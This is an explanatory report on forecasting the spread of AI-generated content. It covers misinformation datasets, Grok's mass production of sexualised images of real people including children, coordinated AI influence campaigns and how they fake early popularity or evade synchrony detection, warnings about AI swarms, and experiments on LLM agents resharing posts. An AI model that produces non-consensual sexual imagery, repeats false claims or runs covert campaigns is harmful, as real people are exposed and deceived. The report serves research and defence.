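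Drolsbach and colleagues describe AI-generated misinformation as significantly more likely to go viral, but their models predict average counts, not the chance of passing a cut-off. A few posts with very high counts can raise the average without making a typical post more likely to go viral. CONVEX is better evidence of how likely a post is to go viral, because its measure has an explicit cut-off. The two datasets aren't fully independent, though, since both come from Community Notes and cover much of the same period.

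### The posts that nobody flags

Both datasets include only posts that a volunteer thought misleading enough to write a note about. Drolsbach and colleagues also kept only posts whose notes other users had rated helpful. The datasets therefore leave out most harmless AI pictures and most misleading ones that nobody noticed. The results compare AI-generated misinformation with other misinformation, not AI-generated content with ordinary posts.

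People are more likely to write notes about posts that many users have seen, so the posts in the sample are more popular than misinformation in general. This bias may be stronger for AI-generated posts, which would distort the comparison. They waited longer for their first note, perhaps because volunteers often notice them only after they have spread widely.

Uneven flagging could make AI images seem more likely to go viral than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 AI images and 1,000 photos with false captions, and ten of each go viral. Volunteers write notes on all the viral posts, but on only 40% of the other AI images and 60% of the other photos. The dataset would then contain 406 AI images, of which 2.5% went viral, and 604 photos, of which 1.7% did. AI images would seem to go viral about 1.5 times as often, despite there being no real difference. In CONVEX, the corresponding ratio for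 images is about 1.7, so uneven flagging could account for a good part of that difference.

The bias could also run the other way, because Chrysidis and colleagues had to leave out posts that were no longer accessible. If X or the posters tend to take down AI fakes after they become notorious, some of the biggest AI hits are missing and the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### Smaller accounts and more posts

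In the misinformation that Drolsbach and colleagues studied, AI-generated posts came from accounts with an average of 596,041 followers, compared with 881,884 for other posts. The accounts were also newer, averaging 6.9 years old compared with 8.3. Both follower averages are large, though a few accounts with tens of millions of followers can raise an average like this. AI-generated posts still got more reposts despite their smaller initial audience, so a team that watches only the largest accounts would miss more of them. It might also find their spread harder to forecast, since Cheng and colleagues' predictions on Facebook were much more accurate for pages with large audiences than for individuals.

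AI also helps people post more. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, but only 13 Instagram posts did. The hashtags had nothing to do with AI, so people would have come across these videos without looking for them.

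Stanusch and colleagues found 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 of which came from what they call "agentic AI accounts", meaning accounts whose ten most recent posts were all AI-generated. An account could meet this definition without an AI agent running it. Many of these accounts post one idea over and over with small changes, such as Donald Trump as a toddler in different scenes. The researchers compare this to trying every combination on a lock.

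Posting many videos makes a hit much more likely. If each video has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, an account that posts a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one, assuming that the videos succeed or fail independently. Raising each video's chance to 1.56% would increase this only to 79%. Posting a hundred videos instead of one therefore raises the chance of a hit far more than the advantage that CONVEX shows for each AI image.

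This could make a poster's record less useful for prediction. Martin and colleagues found that the average number of retweets on a user's past tweets was one of the best predictors available before posting. An account that posts hundreds of failures for every hit has a low average but still produces hits regularly.

Stanusch and colleagues also found that TikTok users shared AI videos about 1.15 times as often as other videos. However, the audit covered only videos that had already reached the top of the search results, so it can't show what fraction of AI videos succeed or what their first viewers had in common.

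*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) used a detector to score nearly a million LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited them. It then compared posts by the same person, which removes differences in fame and audience. This comparison covered 559,149 posts by 106,968 people who had posted at least twice. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same person's other posts got 1.5% more reactions and comments, or about one extra for the median post.

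Length, links, formatting, tone and requests such as "comment below" accounted for 92.4% of this small difference in engagement. AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, and both were associated with more engagement. Someone who wrote long posts without links could presumably get much the same benefit without AI. People may also use AI more on posts they care about, which would produce a difference even if AI contributed nothing.

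As on TikTok, posting volume was a factor. Wu and colleagues split each user's posting history in half and found that users whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half and posted 10.7% more often. The LinkedIn data had no share counts, so these results show that people responded to AI-assisted posts but not whether they shared them.

### A near-perfect score on Reddit

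In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) seem to show that the spread of AI-generated images is almost perfectly predictable. They grouped 5,660 image posts from five Reddit communities into 1,804 cascades by matching image addresses, links between posts and similar uploads by the same person. They used software to identify AI-generated images and misinformation, then trained models to predict which cascades would go viral. The AUC was 0.995 using features of how an image spread, 0.957 using features of the images and text, and 0.998 using both.

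These very high scores show how well a model can recognise a viral cascade after the fact, because Chauhan and colleagues calculated statistics such as the number of communities reached and the average delay between reposts over each whole cascade. They describe the spreading features as early signals, and one of them, the time to the first repost, is early, but they give no cut-off for the data the model uses. Cheng and colleagues' AUC of 0.877 was much lower, but their model used data from only five reshares.

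The content features have the same problem, because Chauhan and colleagues averaged them over every post in a cascade, including the last ones. The most influential predictors were the counts of posts their software had labelled as AI-generated or as misinformation. A cascade with twenty AI-labelled posts must have at least twenty posts, so these counts partly reveal how large the cascade became.

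The way the researchers rebuilt the cascades makes the task even easier. Reddit has no follower network that shows who got an image from whom. When a post didn't link to an earlier one, the researchers connected it to the post immediately before it, which produces a single-file chain. They measured virality as the average distance between posts in the tree, called structural virality, and in a single-file chain this depends only on the number of posts. Their averages fit this pattern, with mean depth exactly one less than mean cascade size in every group (4.13 and 5.13 for AI-generated images). A high structural virality score may therefore just mean that people uploaded the image many times.

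This also seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing community spread on AI-generated items, since the spreading features included how many of the five communities a cascade reached. But hardly any cascade reached more than one. The average was 1.000 for images labelled only as AI-generated and 1.106 for those also labelled as misinformation. With so little variation, the number of communities couldn't distinguish hits from failures, so the result isn't evidence for or against Weng and colleagues' view.

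A platform could run a proper test fairly easily. It could take AI-generated and human-made images that had each reached fifty reposts, record how those reposts were spread across communities and how quickly they arrived, and see which measure better identified the eventual top 10% in each group. Outsiders would find this harder because they would need a map of the network and a reliable way to tell which images were AI-generated.

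The Reddit averages raise some doubts about simple rules. Posts with AI-generated images that weren't labelled as misinformation had a mean score of 1,809, compared with 6,321 for posts with neither label. This is the opposite of the pattern on X, but the two comparisons differ because the X datasets contain only misleading posts. The Reddit figures are also raw averages from very different communities, including one devoted to deepfakes, so the gap may have more to do with where people posted the images than with how they made them.

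AI-generated images also took longer on average to get their first repost (352 hours, compared with 126 for images with neither label), but their cascades were more than twice as large. If early speed predicted popularity here as it did in Shulman and colleagues' tests, the images with neither label should have spread more. But these are averages, and among AI-generated images, those reposted sooner may still have spread more than those reposted later. A "repost" in this data could also be someone uploading an old picture weeks later without having seen the earlier post.

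### One message in many versions

All of these comparisons treat each post or image as a separate item. That is reasonable for studying a single fake photograph, but generative AI makes it easy to produce a new version for every post. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on campaigns that do this, describes large volumes of content with related meanings but different styles, which can overwhelm older defences.

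Splitting a message into versions changes the early signs that a forecaster might use. Suppose someone has a language model write ten versions of a false claim, each aimed at a different community, and fifty people in each community share their version. If a forecaster counts the versions separately, each has 50 shares in a single community, so its entropy across communities is 0 bits and, on Weng and colleagues' account, it appears to have narrow appeal. If the forecaster counts them as one item, it has 500 shares spread evenly over ten communities, which gives an entropy of 3.32 bits and suggests broad appeal.

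The measured speed also changes. If all ten versions start at the same moment and gain shares at the same steady rate, the combined item reaches fifty shares ten times as fast as any single version. The same events can therefore look faster and broader when the forecaster counts the versions together instead of separately.

A popularity cut-off can fail in the same way. If a post needs 50,000 reactions to count as viral, ten versions of the same message with 10,000 each will all fall short, despite 100,000 reactions in total. CONVEX would record ten AI-generated posts that didn't go viral. Its virality share could then understate how far AI-generated messages spread, even if it is right about individual posts.

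Combining versions by meaning can also mislead forecasters. The toddler videos of Trump on TikTok share a format, but each may have found its own audience. A forecaster who groups them as one item may mistake a popular genre for a fast-growing cascade.

### The undressing requests made to Grok

Sometimes an instruction to a model spreads, and each use of it produces a new output. This happened on X around the start of 2026. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let its chatbot Grok, which has an account on X, edit images. Anyone could reply to a photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many people asked it to undress women and children in real photos.

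The requests began slowly. The Quint searched X and found that the first recent one that Grok fulfilled came from an account based in Canada on 17 December. The number rose on 27 December, when one user in South East Asia made such requests under several people's posts, and by 30 December there had been hundreds. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

Grok made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it made in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), who reported these figures in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualised pictures of women.

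Other counts are of a similar order. The researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), which would be about 160,000 a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images Grok made in the group's slightly longer period gives about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group's total is higher partly because it includes men and children. It estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children.

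None of these figures measures how many people saw a typical image. But Grok was posting nearly half a million images a day, so probably only a small fraction reached a wide audience. A system that looked for viral images would probably have found few, because each image was a new file showing a different person. The behaviour had still clearly gone viral, but an observer would have had to count requests to see that.

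Requests for sexualised images are hard to count because people worded them in so many ways. Users were coaching one another on prompts, according to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*, so the wording changed as the behaviour spread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, later collected public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. Of the 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, they confirmed 1,526 in which someone asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one.

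They identified eleven kinds of request, including changes of outfit, pose and fabric, and three-quarters of the conversations combined two or more. Only 5.2% asked specifically for swimwear, so tracking the word "bikini" because it was common in January would have missed most of this later abuse. The change may partly be a response to X's rules. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored such requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

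A small share of users also made many of the requests. The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, and Fontana and colleagues found that 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the conversations and the nine most active for 20%. If requests were similarly concentrated in January, the number of images greatly overstates how many people had taken up the behaviour.

By 30 December, an observer counting requests could have seen them climb from one to hundreds in under two weeks, which is fast growth by most definitions. Predicting millions would still have been hard, because the surge followed a post by the platform's best-known user. Some of the growth may not have come from copying, since Grok's image editing was new and many people could have thought of misusing it on their own.

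The European Commission opened an investigation into X early in 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats it as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. Regulators and researchers have concentrated on how many images Grok made and whom they showed. Nobody seems to have published a map showing whether the first people to request these images came from one community or many. Because the requests were public, someone with access to X's data could still make one. But it would cover only one trend that spread, and testing whether early adopters can predict virality would also require data on prompts that a few people tried and nobody else copied.

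## Whether coordinated AI campaigns change what early popularity means

If fifty people from ten communities each decide to share a video, their choices suggest that other people will like it too, but if one person controls all fifty accounts, the same pattern shows only where that person placed the accounts. A *coordinated campaign* is a set of accounts under common direction that promote the same message while appearing independent.

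The argument that AI campaigns will make early signs unreliable starts from the idea that early adopters help predict virality because they choose an item freely, which makes them a rough sample of the people who might see it next. A campaign replaces this sample with accounts it has selected. Language models can write plausible posts for many communities at little cost, so these fake samples should become common and more often mislead forecasters who rely on early adopters.

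### Fifty accounts that look like broad appeal

Suppose a campaign controls fifty accounts, five in each of ten communities, and they are the first to share a fake video, which makes them its *seeds*. Weng and colleagues' measure, the entropy across communities, is 3.32 bits for this video. It would be the same for a hashtag that fifty unconnected people had taken up evenly across ten communities, so a model that used only this measure would make the same forecast for both.

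The even spread is a small clue of coordination. If fifty people came at random from ten equally large communities, the chance of getting exactly five from each would be about one in two million, and the entropy would average about 3.19 bits. But real communities differ in size, and few campaigns would spread people this evenly, so a forecaster couldn't depend on this clue.

The damage to forecasts depends on how common such campaigns are. At the rates in Weng and colleagues' 2013 test, about 42 of every 68 hashtags that the model flags go viral, a precision of 62%. If campaigns added seven items that looked equally broad but that nobody outside the campaign shared, precision would fall to 56%. If they added 68, it would fall to 31%. In both cases, the model would still catch the same 42 viral hashtags.

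### Whether free choice is what makes early adopters informative

Weng and colleagues think that broad appeal causes low concentration. This supports the first step of the argument, because a campaign that places a video by hand produces low concentration without broad appeal.

False early popularity can become real, as the reversed ranking in the music market showed. A campaign that fakes early popularity may therefore make the forecast based on it come true, which faking a spread across communities can't do in the same way.

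Where the accounts are placed can still have some effect. Fifty accounts spread across ten communities show the video to people in all ten, which gives it ten chances to catch on. If people must hear a rumour from two contacts before they believe it, two controlled accounts with the same followers can also provide both, as long as the followers believe the accounts belong to separate people.

Campaigns were choosing early adopters long before language models could write convincing posts. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, studied 14 million tweets that shared 400,000 articles in 2016 and 2017. Bots were especially active just after a low-credibility article appeared, before it went viral, so its earliest adopters were a poor sample of the public. The bots also directed replies and mentions at users with many followers, and people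 reshared what the bots had posted.

### What language models make cheap

Recent cases leave little doubt that one operator can now write for many audiences. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported tracing about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency used Anthropic's model Claude to help produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different readers. It promoted them with 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters. In Bangladesh, a single person used a program that had Claude write fake news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories.

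However, writing good text doesn't give a campaign an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt. OpenAI traced six of them to different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are too few to measure the effect of followers, but they show how differently text from the same prompt can perform.

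Working accounts are also harder to get than text. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation published in September 2026, reports that an Israeli company, IntelEye, bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave them to AI agents. Its co-founder said only about 1,000 worked.

Language also limits AI campaigns. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that models still perform much worse in many African languages than in English, and that a grammatical post may not persuade people in a particular political and cultural setting. They also note that experiments showing how cheaply AI can write propaganda don't establish what a whole campaign would cost.

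These limits matter for the example of fifty accounts in ten communities. In a map of mutual follows like Weng and colleagues', an account that no football fans follow back isn't part of the football community, however well it imitates a fan. In the first weeks of LKM's campaign, the fake personas that followed its X accounts were mostly tied to the Democratic Republic of Congo. If fake accounts are linked mainly to one another, a method such as Infomap would probably put them in a community of their own, so their shares would look concentrated instead of broad.

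This is an inference, since nobody appears to have run such a method on an exposed AI campaign. It also depends on how the forecaster defines communities, because a fake account could more easily pass as a member if the forecaster assigned accounts by language, topic or where they post. Current evidence suggests that language models have made it easy to sound like a member of many communities, but not to form connections in them.

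### Telling seeded items from popular ones

When a campaign has accounts inside real communities, the clearest difference should appear after its seeds have shared the video. If the video has broad appeal, people with no connection to the seeds will share it too.

Zhao and colleagues' measure of infectiousness can show how much this matters. Suppose the 50 controlled accounts have 100 followers each, all 5,000 followers have had time to react, and five of them have shared the video. A forecaster who counts all 55 shares as reactions gets an infectiousness of 1.1%. If each share reaches another 100 people, it leads to an average of 1.1 further shares, so the forecaster would expect the cascade to keep growing.

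But the fifty seeds would have shared the video whatever they thought of it. Without them, there are five shares among 5,000 people, or 0.1%. At that rate, each share leads to only 0.1 more, so the cascade is about to die out.

The forecaster doesn't need to identify every seed. If they miss ten of the fifty, infectiousness appears to be 0.3%, and they still predict that the cascade will fade. Timing is harder, because independent users take a while to react and a warning is most useful before they do.

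**Synchrony**, meaning accounts acting at nearly the same time, can be detected sooner. On 11 September 2025, LKM's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, which Anthropic took as a sign of coordination. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. This is weaker evidence by itself, because many people may react to a tweet in that time.

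Similar wording is also ambiguous evidence of coordination, because supporters of a cause often paste one another's messages without being asked to. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) reports on an analysis of a false claim about a Texas Senate candidate. The analysis found 605 copied or nearly identical posts on X but no independent proof of coordination.

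The accounts' shared history can help settle such cases. Most of LKM's fake accounts were created in June and July 2025. In OpenAI's case, the accounts that quoted the same tweet were all created in late 2025 and had few posts and few or no followers. If independent users had created their accounts evenly over ten years, a group of fifty would include, on average, fewer than one from any given two-month period. Thirty from the same two months would be unlikely to be a coincidence unless something had caused a wave of sign-ups.

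Once investigators have linked accounts to an operator, they can calculate entropy across operators instead of communities. Fifty accounts run by fifty independent people have an entropy of 5.64 bits, while fifty accounts run by one operator have an entropy of zero because they reflect one decision.

An older test suggests that promoted campaigns are easier to detect after waiting for more data. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Early detection of promoted campaigns on social media*, trained models to distinguish hashtags that advertisers had paid Twitter to promote from those that had trended by themselves. The AUC was 0.75 when a hashtag began trending and rose above 0.95 with data from afterwards. Information about the users was more helpful early on, while information about timing and the network became more helpful later. That fits the clues above, since an account's history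 is visible as soon as it posts but independent reactions take time to arrive.

The promoted hashtags were advertisements, though, and their buyers weren't trying to pass as ordinary users. A covert campaign would probably be harder to identify.

Researchers have since adapted detection to AI-written messages. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) tested a method on real streams of posts with GPT-written messages planted in them. The method scores each message for how likely it is to be AI-generated, then combines the scores by user, period and topic. It recovered clear patterns from the simulated campaigns, and in data from the 2024 US presidential election it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

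Combining messages helps because a detector that is unreliable on one post can be informative about a group. If a detector flags 70% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, it would flag about 35 of fifty AI-written posts, but only about five of fifty human ones. This shows only that AI wrote the posts, not that they were coordinated, because many independent people now use AI to write. Grimme's study also did not test whether coordinated AI campaigns go viral, and no study appears to have repeated Varol and colleagues' comparison on such campaigns.

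### When early popularity becomes a stronger or weaker sign

Coordinated campaigns can make early popularity a stronger or weaker sign of later popularity. They can make it stronger when a ranked feed responds to early likes. In the earlier example, a video shown to 200 people needed 20 likes before the platform showed it to 2,000 more. A dull video that 2% of viewers like would get about four likes and spread no further. If a campaign adds 16 fake likes, the video reaches the threshold and gets about 40 real likes from its next 2,000 viewers.

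The early likes predicted a larger audience because they caused it. They didn't predict that the audience would like the video. A video that 10% of viewers liked would have got about 200 likes at the same stage. A feed that repeats the test will soon stop promoting the dull video unless the campaign keeps adding fake likes. A team that wants to limit how many people see harmful content should take the first burst of likes seriously, even if it is fake.

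Early volume can also become more informative when a forecaster adds up all versions of a message. One operator in Kenya had Claude write political tweets in batches of fifty, made to look like the views of ordinary people. In the Russian batch that OpenAI traced, a forecaster who saw only the tweet with 57 views would have thought the message had failed.

Even the combined volume of posts is stronger evidence of a coordinated campaign than of a real audience. Anthropic found that the Kenyan posts stayed within a network of fake accounts and local influencers and didn't reach real people.

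Early popularity is a much weaker sign that content will spread when someone has bought it and no independent users follow. The operators of a campaign aimed at Malaysian voters had a dashboard where they could set the number of artificial views for each target, and in one case they requested a million for the prime minister's account. Anthropic couldn't verify the dashboard's view counts, but a forecaster who trusted such numbers would mistake artificial views for a rapidly growing audience.

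Russian operators were also using bots to inflate view counts on fake videos before the November 2026 US midterms, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The videos included AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats.

The number of accounts can mislead in the same way. In August 2026, X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which had posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Clemson University researcher then checked the bots X had blamed for the backlash against data centres and found that most had no engagement.

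### A fake video that spread within a day

Some campaigns move too fast for a forecaster to wait for better evidence. A well-documented example from 2026 is a video in which a man claimed that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, had abused him as a pupil. The accusation was false and the video was very likely AI-generated. Nobody appears to have published hourly figures, but several accounts of the case give a rough timeline:

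- In September, someone opened an X account using a real man's name and photo, according to Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*.
- On Tuesday 20 October, the day after early voting began, the account posted the video. Fifteen bots shared it at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up.
- By Wednesday 21 October, the video had more than 500,000 views. That day, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the real man had said it wasn't him.
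- The video passed 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.
- Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim when asked about it.

Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that in 2024 had spread a similar false story about Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

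Early sharing speed would have been a correct warning here, since fifteen bots sharing at once would have cut the time to the fifth share to almost nothing. But the bots' shares were not evidence of whether people would like the video. The large account's share was more informative, if that account was acting independently.

The case can't show how well the signal works in general. Bloomberg's report mentions scores of other clips making false claims about Democratic candidates. If most of those also began with a burst of bot shares but never spread widely, a rule that flagged every such burst would produce many false alarms. A fair test would need data from the first few minutes after each clip was posted, including the clips that failed to spread.

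The view counts may also be inflated, since Bloomberg had reported inflated views on fake videos only four days earlier. Even accurate view counts wouldn't measure adoption.

A forecaster who followed only activity on X would have missed the claim's spread through chatbots, however good the early signs were. Neither Gemini's answer nor a person who got the claim from Gemini would appear in the tree of reshares. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the errors partly to a lack of authoritative reporting in the first hours, which left the chatbots with little except the false claim.

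### The warning about AI swarms

The campaigns described so far left clues such as simultaneous posting and new accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that future campaigns may leave fewer. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents would need little human oversight and could work across platforms.

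Each of these abilities would affect a different early sign. Swarms could map social networks and place a story in many unrelated communities, so that groups that usually disagree appeared to have reached the same view. This would be like the seeded example, except that the accounts would have real connections. Agents that varied their wording and timing would be harder to catch with tests that look for synchrony, and agents that had spent months in a community would have more ordinary histories than LKM's accounts did.

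Swarms might also test huge numbers of variants on real users and promote the winners. Early popularity would then contain some real information, since people had responded to the winning variant, but also a good deal of luck. Suppose a swarm shows each of 1,000 equally dull variants to 200 people, with a true like rate of 2%. The average variant gets four likes, but the best will usually get eleven or twelve. A forecaster who saw only that one would think it was about three times as appealing as it is.

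The paper warns about swarms but doesn't measure any swarm's success. It separates documented trends from projections and describes its routes to harm as conditional. Its main technical proposal is continuous monitoring for statistically unlikely coordination, but it notes that real grassroots movements also often act in sudden bursts, so a detector might mistake protesters for bots.

Coordinated campaigns may not reach a wide audience. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran one on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held back human-run campaigns.

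### How far exposed campaigns have reached

AI companies now publish reports on the influence operations they catch among their models' users. The reports often rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six, for the highest impact. Category Three means that content has reached multiple communities on multiple platforms, and Category Four means that it has reached the mainstream media. The table gives a selection of operations, including one from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute.

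| Operation | Reported by | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts on data centres and tariffs | OpenAI, June | Little or no engagement on most posts | One |
| Batches of fifty tweets in Kenya | Anthropic | No sign of reaching real people | One |
| LKM's news sites | Anthropic | Little engagement with most articles | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | No spread into real communities | Two |
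| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, August | Few views on typical posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on Telegram channels | Low Three |
| Russian batches of tweets | OpenAI, February | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | High Three |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | OpenAI, February | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts, but articles on regional news sites | Low Four |
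| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Daily FM broadcasts | Four |

The ratings don't measure virality. The Argentine operation reached Category Four because news sites carried some of its articles, even though its Facebook posts got almost no response. A post could reach millions on one platform and get a lower rating. The evidence in the third column is more useful to a forecaster, and in most cases it shows very little response from real people.

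Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them, with one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Most of the content drew little or no real engagement. The content with the widest real reach was distributed by state media, through channels such as radio and global television. A broadcaster already has an audience, so its stories' reach doesn't depend on the first fifty accounts to share them. In an earlier case, from 2025, Anthropic found an influence-for-hire service that had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of its content went viral.

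These reports probably understate what AI campaigns can do. The companies see only operations that use their own models, and they sometimes shut those operations down before they can build an audience. Once an operation's content is live, Anthropic has to rely on public information to follow it. An operator using a downloaded model would leave no record with either company. The reports therefore show that many AI campaigns fail, but they can't show what share succeed.

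Evidence also conflicts on how autonomous campaigns have become. The Jerusalem Post describes agents from Chinese, Iranian and Israeli groups that opened fake accounts by themselves and ran thousands of them. US officials said that AI had handled every stage of the campaigns. Meta also reported in August 2026 that bad actors had built AI into systems that produce and distribute content with little human involvement. But in October, Schroeder and colleagues wrote in their paper on Africa that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

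The difference may be partly one of definition. The October paper sets out four levels: people who use AI to write posts, fake personas that people direct, agents that adapt their own tactics, and swarms that revise their own goals. Agents that open accounts and post comments could reach the third level without coming close to the fourth. IntelEye's co-founder said its agents' comments, which were meant to boost engagement, weren't very successful. He also denied that the company ran influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research. Running many accounts automatically is evidently possible, but none of these reports shows that it has produced a large audience.

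Schroeder and colleagues expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come before fully autonomous ones. AI would translate and vary a message, while influencers, activists or other real account holders would choose what to post. Their accounts would have ordinary histories and real followers in real communities, so the clues that exposed LKM would be much weaker. A forecaster would have to measure how many people outside the organised group shared the message after seeing it.

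## What controlled experiments show about spread among AI agents

Researchers usually have to infer why people share something from records of what they shared, and those records rarely distinguish influence between friends from similar tastes. With AI agents, a researcher can test this more directly by describing a situation to a language model, asking whether it would share a post, and repeating the question hundreds of times while changing one detail. The answers show how likely a single agent is to share in each situation. The researcher can use these probabilities to predict what a whole network of agents will do, then run the network to check the prediction.

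### Measuring how one agent responds

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, would reshare four one-sentence political posts. One post said that migration must be limited, another that it must be stopped, a third that the police should be defunded, and the fourth that everybody should have the right to own a gun. The researchers told the model that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They then showed it a post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would reshare the post, yes or no.

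This gave them a response function, f(m, k), the chance that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They used 200 queries to estimate f for each pair of m and k, and covered 147 values of k, up to 155 contacts, which took about two million queries per post.

In their networks, an agent gets a new chance to share each time another of its contacts does. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is one minus the chance that it declined every time:

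F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

Suppose an agent has a 0.2 chance of sharing after one contact shares and, if it declines, a 0.5 chance after a second contact does. The chance that it declines both times is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it has a 0.6 chance of sharing on one of those two occasions.

An agent's chance of sharing a post depended on how many contacts it had as well as on the fraction of them that had shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the chance was at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them had, or about a third. Agents with 152 contacts reached that point at a higher number, 12 to 18, but a lower fraction, about a tenth.

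People may behave differently. Baumann and Starnini cite research in which Skype users with many contacts and those with few appeared to need the same fraction of their contacts to adopt a feature before they did. On Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any given message because more messages competed for their attention.

Sharing rates differed most between posts when an agent had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was about guns and 2% of the time if it was about stopping migration. The gun post's spread was close to simple contagion and the migration post's was clearly complex, although both tests used the same model. The wording may explain some of this difference, since the researchers tried only one version of each post.

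### How many seeds it takes to tip a network

Baumann and Starnini then built networks of 1,000 agents and queried the model separately for each decision. Two of the three network types linked agents at random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, agents had about six contacts on average, but a few hubs had far more than the rest. The researchers picked the seeds at random and varied their number.

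On the two denser networks, cascades jumped in size at a tipping point. The table shows the share of seeds, calculated from the response function, at which a cascade reached half of the agents.

| Post | Random links, 2 contacts on average | Random links, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | Not reached with 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
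| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

A count of early adopters is therefore of little use to a forecaster who doesn't also know which post is spreading and on what kind of network. On the network with hubs, 100 seeds would be enough for the post about limiting migration to take over, but the post about stopping migration would stall. The gun post was unusual because it took over most easily on the sparsest network. Agents there had few contacts, so a single contact was often enough to persuade them.

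Close to a tipping point, knowing the post, the network and the number of seeds isn't enough either to predict whether the post will spread. The post took over the network in some runs and died out in others, even though the settings were identical.

The response function predicted the simulated cascades closely, although the post about the police spread slightly earlier than expected. Baumann and Starnini say they expected this agreement because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the response function captured everything that could affect a decision. The predictions failed badly when they left out the number of contacts, which is more informative than the agreement.

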